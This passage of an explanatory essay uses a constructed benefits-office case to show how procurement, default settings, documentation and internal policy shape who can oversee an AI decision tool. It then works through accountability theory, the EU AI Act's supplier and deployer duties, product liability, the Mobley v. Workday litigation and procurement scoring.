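# How procurement, default settings, documentation and internal policy distribute responsibility for AI oversight

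## Formal responsibility and the capacity to intervene

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors what an AI system does and can correct, override or stop it. Laws and ethical guidelines in many countries call for it when an AI system helps make decisions with serious consequences, such as those about job applications, diagnoses or welfare payments. By the time this person, the overseer, becomes involved, other people have usually bought the system, configured it, documented it and written rules for its use. Their choices determine much of what the overseer can see and do.

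Most of those earlier choices are made through four arrangements. Procurement is the purchase of the system, together with the contract. Default settings are those that apply unless someone changes them. Documentation covers the manuals, test reports and records that describe the system, and internal policy is the set of rules an organisation uses to assign tasks and authority to its staff.

### The benefits office

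A constructed example shows how the four fit together. A city benefits office buys a tool that reads claims for housing support and recommends whether the office should refuse them. A caseworker must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. By her first day, other people have made these decisions:

| Arrangement | Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The city rents a finished product and gets no right to test the model inside it | The purchasing department and the supplier |
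| Procurement | The city owes the full annual fee even if the office stops using the tool | The purchasing department and the supplier |
| Default settings | The tool recommends refusal above a risk score that is the same for every customer | The supplier's engineers; the office's IT manager left the score alone |
| Default settings | Approval takes one click, while an override needs a typed justification | The supplier's interface designers |
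| Documentation | The manual gives a single accuracy figure for all types of claim | The supplier's technical writers |
| Documentation | The short guide for caseworkers omits the manual's list of known errors, irregular earnings among them | The office's project manager |
| Internal policy | The caseworker is "the decision-maker" for every claim she approves | The director of benefits |
| Internal policy | Only a steering group, which meets once a month, may suspend the tool | The director of benefits |
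| Internal policy | Each caseworker has a daily target for closed claims | The team manager |

Nobody in the right-hand column did anything outrageous. Suppose a cleaner works double shifts for one month, and the tool treats that month's pay as her normal income. It recommends refusal, the caseworker approves, and the cleaner loses her rent money. When she complains, the only name in the file is the caseworker's.

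### Answering for an outcome and changing it

Formal responsibility means that a law, contract or policy names someone who must answer for a system. Capacity to intervene means having the information, time, skill, authority and technical means to change what the system does. The director's policy makes the caseworker the decision-maker, so she has full formal responsibility. But she can intervene only in the claim on her screen, by overriding the tool's recommendation. She cannot change the score at which the tool recommends refusal, find out how often it misreads irregular earnings, or switch it off while someone investigates.

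Accountability is broader than either. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Anyone setting up such a relation has to decide who answers, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The paper also distinguishes accountability, which means answering for a harm, from liability, which means compensating the victim. In the benefits office, the director's policy specifies only who answers, and it names the person who knows least about the tool. The forum might be an appeals tribunal, the city council, a journalist or the cleaner herself.

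*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must designate and train people, often several people at different levels. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. The paper describes at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts individual outputs. Systemic oversight examines aggregate behaviour and leads to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The caseworker belongs to the real-time layer, but the cleaner's problem comes from an error that repeats across claims. Such an error is found most easily by comparing many claims and can be fixed only by changing the tool. If the office has assigned nobody to systemic oversight, a careful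 caseworker can help individual claimants, but the tool will keep making the error.

Under the account in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), her approval does not move the burden from the office to her. The book describes oversight as a control that an organisation puts in place, and argues that accountability under data-protection law stays with the organisation however many proposals a reviewer approves. It offers this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an AI agent acts for and the person who reviews the agent's work.

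It can also be fair to make people answer for things they could not change at the time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend strict moral answerability, which holds regardless of fault. They are concerned with AI agents, which carry out long tasks without asking permission at each step. The person who deploys an agent can set its rules, its limits and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. They argue that this earlier opportunity for precaution grounds the duty to answer later. Applied to the benefits office, the argument would make the director, the IT manager and the purchasing department answerable. The caseworker had no such opportunity beforehand, and afterwards she can intervene at most in the single claim.

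### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. He thought that two familiar responses, holding the official at the top responsible and holding the whole organisation responsible, both distort the notion of responsibility. He preferred to judge officials personally, by what they each caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

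Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, shows how those two criteria can assign responsibility in organisations. Ordinarily, a person counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without that person's act or omission. This test must be modified for organisations because people are replaceable. A purchasing officer can say that a colleague would have signed the contract if he had not, but the colleague could say the same, and so could everyone else, which would leave nobody responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act.

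Under the test of voluntariness, an official can offer two excuses, ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson's example is pressure to finish a job fast, which raises the risk that people will compromise on safety. The daily target in the benefits office creates the same kind of pressure, so the team manager cannot plead ignorance. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options, which for Thompson narrows their responsibility but does not remove it. The caseworker is therefore responsible for how she used her override on the cleaner's claim, but not for the risk score.

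Even a patient inquiry of this kind leaves some of the harm unaccounted for. Each person made a small mistake or none, and if the tool has misread hundreds of claims, the harm is out of proportion to all of the mistakes together. Thompson proposes shifting attention from outcomes to the design of the organisation. He would have the organisation assign particular people, in advance, to monitor its structure and correct or report defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if those people neglect the task. They would have to be both independent and well informed, and he concedes that these requirements conflict, since much of what one learns about an organisation comes from friends inside it. He also acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

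Computing makes responsibility even harder to trace. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, have since extended to machine learning. The first is "many hands". No single person in a software firm makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other firms' programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more parties, because developers often build on another company's general-purpose model for uses that company never examined.

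The next barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming. Statistical systems can make this habit seem respectable. If a tumour detector has an advertised accuracy of 94 per cent, its makers can describe any missed tumour as an expected error, even though people chose to accept that error rate. The single accuracy figure in the benefits tool's manual could be used in the same way. People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet played a causal part but intended nothing. Her last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do in the licence terms. Cooper and colleagues add a variant in which the maker blames the user for misusing a system whose interface was unclear or misleading.

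Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that what they call "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility dissipates, result from design decisions about the technology and the institution that uses it, rather than inevitably from the technology's complexity. They also describe an old bargain of public service, in which officials give up much of their discretion and in return carry little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules. The caseworker's office has kept the restrictions on her discretion but withdrawn that protection from blame.

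### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person must have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to serve that purpose.

Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, as does a person who has only what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option can still be real. The caseworker's override is real because the cleaner gets her money if the caseworker types the justification. How much power is enough depends on the setting. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the paper suggests that it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard an output and report the problem to the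 supplier. By that standard, the caseworker has enough power over each claim, provided that somebody reads her reports, but she has almost no power over the repeated error.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. The caseworker knows the benefit rules and can read a payslip, but she does not know that the system handles irregular earnings poorly, because the project manager left that out of her guide. Her screen also shows the system's verdict first, and people who see a verdict first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. One possible remedy, which Sterz and colleagues mention, is to show the verdict only after the reviewer has formed a view.

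A person has self-control, in their sense, if she can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A tool that is usually right undermines it more subtly, because it becomes reasonable to attend to something else. After a long period without problems, this habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness.

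Fitting intentions, the least technical of the four, require the overseer to want to do the job properly. Even without malice, the caseworker has conflicting aims. She must meet a daily target as a processor of claims and catch errors as their overseer, and every override takes time. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness. They add that a duty to explain oneself may make people more attentive, but someone who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand.

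On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If the director of the benefits office signs a policy making the caseworker formally responsible, the caseworker is still not morally responsible for a recurring error that she could neither see nor correct. All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much of each is enough, so two managers looking at the same screen could disagree about whether the conditions are met. An overseer who has the means to intervene may also fail to use them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do AI research, separates the capacity for oversight from the oversight that an organisation actually achieves, because cost or negligence may lead it to leave the capacity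 unused.

Some experimental evidence suggests that overseers feel less responsible when their choice is only nominal. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants watch a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced a failure. Participants with one selectable action felt less morally responsible than the rest, but having two, four or six made no significant difference. The single-action group also chose correctly more often, because the software had greyed out only wrong answers. All participants could reject every action on offer, but they did so in fewer than two per cent of decisions.

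The participants were not professional overseers, nothing real was at stake, and the study measured how responsible participants felt, which may differ from the responsibility they deserved. Still, the result suggests that the caseworker with two buttons on her screen will probably feel responsible, because she has a choice of sorts. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to supply pseudo-choices to produce this feeling. They agree with Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on such choices should not satisfy a legal requirement.

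### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails in public, people often blame the person nearest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had limited control over what it did. Elish develops the idea from accidents in nuclear power and aviation and applies it to self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

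At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and part of the core melted. Newspapers reported human error. Elish grants that the operators erred, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also tolerated the clogging pipe that set off the accident for weeks beforehand.

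Her account of the autopilot is closer to the case of the benefits office. American aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while computers took over more and more of the flying. The certification standard treats an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only count as the pilot's. The approval step puts the caseworker in the same position, because the supplier sells the benefits tool as an aid that only recommends decisions to a human. When a caseworker approves a wrong refusal, it formally counts as the caseworker's failure, and the tool is treated as having worked normally.

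Elish distinguishes the crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to intend the result; how people built and certified the system is enough to produce it. She also distinguishes it from Nissenbaum's barriers, which explain why gaps in accountability arise, whereas the crumple zone describes how operators come to fill them.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had already traced the fault, after months of inquiry, by the time the accidents became public. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely immediately after a well-publicised accident. Her evidence concerns perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and she does not address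 legal liability. For the benefits office, this suggests that if the cleaner's case alone reaches the newspapers, the caseworker is the obvious person to name. If an auditor first finds the same error in hundreds of files, the supplier and the director will have more to explain.

### What each arrangement controls

A reviewer's presence is therefore weak evidence of oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask organisations to give accountable people the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes, revise policies or suspend use. Whether the caseworker has any of these depends on the people responsible for procurement, default settings, documentation and internal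 policy.

Procurement determines whether the supplier must give the office access to the model and its test results, notify it of changes, and let it stop using the tool without paying a penalty. If the purchasing department did not obtain the right to test the tool, no manager can give that right to the caseworker.

Default settings determine which outputs the system holds for a person to review and what happens if that person does nothing. They also determine how much effort each of the reviewer's possible answers takes, so it matters if one answer takes a click and another requires typing a paragraph.

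Documentation determines what she can learn about the tool beyond her own experience. A tribunal or an auditor will later depend on the same records to reconstruct what happened.

Internal policy determines who holds the oversight role, how much time and training they get, and who is accountable when a claim goes wrong. It also grants or withholds stop authority, the recognised permission to suspend a system without first asking someone else. Internal policy is the only arrangement the director could change immediately without the supplier's consent. But a caseworker newly authorised to stop the tool would still need a control that pauses it, and the city would still owe the fee for the months the tool was idle.

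## How the law divides duties between suppliers and deployers

The law settles some of this for the city and its supplier. If the city is in the European Union, both have duties under the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the organisation using the system the "deployer". Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these systems are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits.

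The benefits tool is therefore a high-risk system, and the caseworker's approval does not change that. The European Commission took the view in draft guidelines that a system can count as high-risk no matter how closely people are involved in its decisions, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

### What the supplier builds and what the deployer does

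*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires a supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The supplier builds some oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". In the benefits tool, the supplier would build in a control that pauses all recommendations, and the city would have a second caseworker re-examine some refusals each week. The supplier may rely on either type of measure alone, as long as the measures suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The supplier therefore decides, before any customer signs a contract, how much of the oversight the customer will have to do.

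The supplier must also deliver the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it safely. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access and causal power. Their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend heavily on workloads and targets, which the deployer sets. Article 14 specifies a number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For these systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

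*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, contains the deployer's duties. Most of them have a counterpart on the supplier's side:

| What oversight needs | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Make its limits understandable and describe them in the instructions for use (Articles 13 and 14) | Follow the instructions and assign people with the necessary competence and training (Article 26(1) and (2)) |
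| Power over an output | Let the overseer disregard, override or reverse it (Article 14) | Give the overseer the necessary authority and support (Article 26(2)) |
| Power to stop the system | Provide a stop button or a similar procedure (Article 14) | Suspend use when there is reason to think the system presents a risk (Article 26(5)) |
| Records | Make the system log events automatically (Article 12) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26(6)) |
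| Discovery of faults | Review experience from use and correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules (Articles 20 and 72) | Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities (Article 26(5)) |

The deploying organisation must suspend use of the system when it has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even if staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay. An office in which only a monthly steering group can suspend the tool would struggle to comply. Article 26 also does not settle whose knowledge counts. If a caseworker has noticed the trouble with irregular earnings and her manager has not, it is debatable whether the city has "reason to consider" that the system poses a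 risk.

Whoever controls the logs must keep them. The city rents a finished product, so the logs may be on the supplier's servers. In that case the supplier must keep them, and the contract determines whether the city can read them. Article 26 also requires the city to tell the cleaner that a high-risk system assisted in the decision about her, which she was not told in the original story.

### What Article 26(3) leaves undecided

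Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the supplier has indicated. The city may not drop these measures, but it can choose how many overseers to appoint, how senior they are, how many cases each one handles, whether they also have production targets, and whether any of them may stop the tool without asking. The only limit on these choices is the requirement in Article 26(2) that overseers have the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support.

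Suppose the instructions call for an independent review of every recommended refusal, a proper review takes twenty minutes, and the tool recommends 120 refusals a day. The office then needs forty hours of review a day, or almost six caseworkers working seven hours each. If it assigns two, each refusal gets seven minutes. Article 26 sets no staffing ratio or minimum review time for judging whether that is enough.

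A fixed staffing ratio would suit few deployers, since a hospital ward at night and a small lender need different arrangements. Without one, an authority that wants to show that support was inadequate has to argue from the errors that got through or from the supplier's instructions. This makes the instructions the closest thing to a staffing standard. The authority can hold the city to an instruction that specifies an independent review of every refusal, but it has little to enforce if the instructions recommend only that "qualified staff should review outputs".

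Official guidance may eventually narrow the range. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a list of the Commission's plans, includes guidelines for 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers. Technical standards will probably help less. A system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but this presumption does not cover the customer's staffing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of these standards, on quality management for suppliers, and were still working on the rest.

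### When a deployer becomes a provider

Duties can shift after the sale. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's amended text, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For rebranding, the parties may allocate these duties differently by contract.

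A substantial modification is a change after the sale that the supplier did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the supplier assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

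Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the supplier's settings page. The supplier might replace the underlying model with a newer version. Each of these could change who gets rejected, and Schnurr considers it unclear which of them cross the legal threshold. The answer depends largely on the range of changes the supplier covered in its initial assessment. Customers have room to adjust the cut-off if the supplier assessed many possible values, but may have to carry out a new assessment if it assessed only one.

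The IT manager in the benefits office left the risk score unchanged, perhaps out of inattention, but there is now a legal reason to do so. An organisation that fears becoming a provider is safest keeping every supplier setting, even one that works badly for its clients. Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that may alter a system's risk profile, so guidelines on this point could affect a deployer that only reduces its number of reviewers.

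A change of purpose matters most for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a licensed chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not changed the model. It is unclear whether the same applies if its personnel staff rank candidates themselves but ask the chatbot to summarise CVs. AI agents complicate the question further, because an agent with access to company systems might start doing work that counts as high-risk without anyone having assigned it that purpose. Schnurr finds the rule poorly suited to such cases because it presupposes that somebody chose the use.

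When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original supplier stops being its provider but must help the new one. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, the supplier has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that does so anyway takes on a provider's full responsibility without any right under the Act to the information it needs. The firm arguably had fair warning, but the warning will usually be in terms of service that the purchasing department accepted, and the person who starts ranking CVs with the chatbot may never have seen them.

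Suppliers depend on other companies too. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The city is not a party to the agreements, so it learns only what its supplier tells it about the components.

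CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with four systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The risk tool's supplier recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores outside the range on which it was validated, and it may perform worse even though its own supplier has changed nothing. Each system can remain individually compliant while the combination becomes more dangerous.

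### The new dates and the weaker training duty

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It delays those rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

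Systems already on the market get more time. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reached the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The law firm Cooley adds that the exemption applies by type and model, so a supplier may keep selling new units of an old model if its design remains materially unchanged. If the city installed the benefits tool in 2026 and nobody redesigns it, the caseworker may have to wait until August 2030 for the protections of Articles 14 and 26. The exemption also gives a supplier a reason to postpone a redesign, including one that would make the tool easier to oversee.

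Since February 2025, providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, have had a duty to promote AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus on AI kept the duty but weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the old and new wording together. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They must now take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The Commission and the member states must help them, for instance with practical examples.

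An office could probably meet the new standard by offering a sensible course, even if the caseworker learned little from it. Article 26(2) still sets a stricter requirement, that overseers have the necessary competence and training, but it covers only high-risk systems and applies from the later dates. Until then, the literacy duty is the Act's main training requirement for someone in the caseworker's position.

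### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Authorities can fine a supplier or a deployer for breaching the AI Act, but the Act does not provide compensation for people harmed by an AI system. Some can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

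Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the previous directive, from 1985. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the supplier's servers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of a defective component, which could be the company that trained the underlying model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable, and in some circumstances so can a warehouse and delivery company, a distributor or an online platform. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it back into service counts as a manufacturer, but an ordinary deployer does not.

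Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Because software changes after sale, the manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as updates were within its control. A court assessing whether a product is defective must also consider the effects of the product's ability to continue learning.

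Getting evidence would otherwise be the injured person's greatest difficulty, since the manufacturer holds the test results. A claimant with a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage, so the AI Act's requirements have some indirect force in private claims. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

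Suppose dosing software recommends an overdose and a nurse approves it. The nurse's part in the injury does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. In the patient's claim against the manufacturer, at least, she does not bear the responsibility in the way Elish describes, although the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the hospital. The manufacturer also cannot rely simply on having warned users to check every dose. Under the directive's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and some misuse is foreseeable, such as that of a machine operator whose concentration lapses.

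The directive would not help the cleaner, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. She would have to appeal against the refusal or sue the city under national law, where she might have to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

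### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on whether a supplier can be held liable for its customers' decisions concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

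Federal discrimination law is aimed chiefly at employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she accepted that Workday might be the employers' agent, because it was plausible that they had delegated to it their traditional function of advancing and rejecting applicants. The statutory definition of an employer includes such agents. The judge contrasted Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, with software that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

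The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported the agency theory. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court ruled as it did partly to avoid loopholes. Without such a theory, an employer could attribute a rejection to the software, and the software company could respond that it was not the applicant's prospective employer.

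The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she assumed that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated or that Workday was anyone's agent. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join the age claim. Workday has since argued that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, relying on two appeals court decisions that HR Dive cites. The age claim remains part of the case. In mid-2026 the judge largely refused another request to dismiss amended claims, as Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.

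On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The company argues that the three disputed features came from two different developers, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

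In these filings, the argument about configuration is meant to show that the applicants' experiences differ too much for one trial. It also bears on agency, because the case that employers delegated decisions to Workday is stronger if most of them accepted the settings it supplied than if each decided for itself. Holding a supplier liable would not release the employer. Connecticut has gone further with a law that took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills describes it as barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

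### Oversight that nobody can staff

Workday's defence is that its customers made the decisions. A supplier in the EU could similarly argue that it satisfies Article 14 by prescribing oversight, even if its customer has no means of providing it. In the office with two caseworkers and 120 recommended refusals a day, the supplier could have built a feature that detects irregular earnings and sends those claims to a specialist. Instead, it wrote in the instructions that a trained caseworker must independently review every refusal. The supplier has identified and described an oversight measure, as the Act requires. If the cleaner's claim goes wrong, the supplier can show that the city did not follow the instructions, and the city is in breach of Article 26.

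The duties of suppliers and deployers are linked, so either would fail in its own duty if it relied on the other to do the impossible. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively in use, and a list of tasks is not enough by itself. Any measures left to the deployer must be appropriate for a deployer to implement and suit the context of use. Under Article 9, on risk management, the supplier must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers and the setting in which they will probably use the system. Article 14 also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a caseworker with seven minutes per claim approving too readily. The city, as the deployer, cannot use a lack of staff as an excuse, because Article 26 requires it to provide the necessary support for oversight. If the city sees a risk, it must suspend the tool and report the problem,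 and the supplier must then investigate.

The reply is convincing as a reading of the Act, but someone still has to check that the supplier's half and the deployer's half fit together, and the Act makes that check less likely than it should be. For most stand-alone systems, including the benefits tool, Article 43 lets the supplier assess conformity itself, so no outsider has to compare the prescribed review with the staff that a typical customer has. After the sale, the supplier relies largely on deployers to report problems. A city that reported that its caseworkers could not keep up would be admitting its own breach. It might also have nothing to report, because reviewers with too little time will miss many of the errors that would reveal the problem.

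The instructions for use may not reveal the mismatch either. Article 13 requires them to state the computing and hardware resources the system needs and to describe the oversight measures, but it does not expressly require an estimate of the staff hours those measures will take. A buyer that wants this estimate has to ask for it before signing.

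## What purchase contracts settle about access, testing and suspension

A buyer is most likely to get an answer while suppliers are still competing for the sale. A public purchase usually begins with a statement of need. The buyer then chooses a route to market, compares offers against published criteria, signs a contract and, some years later, decides whether to renew it. Each step settles something about later oversight, even if nobody involved is thinking about it.

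### From the statement of need to renewal

The statement of need describes what the buyer wants a system to do. Suppliers will offer tools that recommend refusals if the benefits office asks for them. If the office asks instead for a tool that lists the evidence missing from each claim, caseworkers will start from the claim rather than from a recommendation. The office can also include how many claims it handles a day and how many hours its staff can spend on review, which suppliers can't learn elsewhere. Suppliers will then find it harder to prescribe a review that the office cannot staff.

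The route to market is the way a buyer reaches suppliers. In an open competition, the buyer writes its own requirements. Ordering from a catalogue or a framework agreement saves months, but the buyer starts from terms that someone else negotiated, perhaps without considering caseworkers.

The evaluation criteria determine whether a supplier gains anything by making oversight easier. Suppose two suppliers offer the office equally capable tools. Supplier A charges €100,000 a year and includes a test copy and separate error rates for each type of claim, while Supplier B charges €80,000 and includes neither. The office allots 60 points to price and 40 to functions. It uses a common formula for price, which divides the lowest price by the supplier's own price and multiplies the result by the points available. A gets 48 points for price and B gets 60. Both get 35 for functions, so B wins by 95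 to 83. If the office had allotted 40 points to price, 40 to functions and 20 to testing and oversight, and had given A 18 points and B 5 for testing and oversight, A would have won by 85 to 80. Public buyers must generally apply the criteria they published, so the office generally can't add the testing and oversight points after it receives the offers.

The contract turns a supplier's assurances into rights, but public contracts for AI seem to contain few rights that concern oversight. In Kim and Kesari's analysis of AI contracts signed by US states, 77 per cent of the material was boilerplate, the standard wording found in contracts of every kind. Transparency accounted for 5.3 per cent, and fairness and accountability for 2.4 per cent. These shares are only a rough guide to how much oversight the contracts allow, because one short sentence can grant a right to test, and boilerplate includes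 useful terms on ending the contract.

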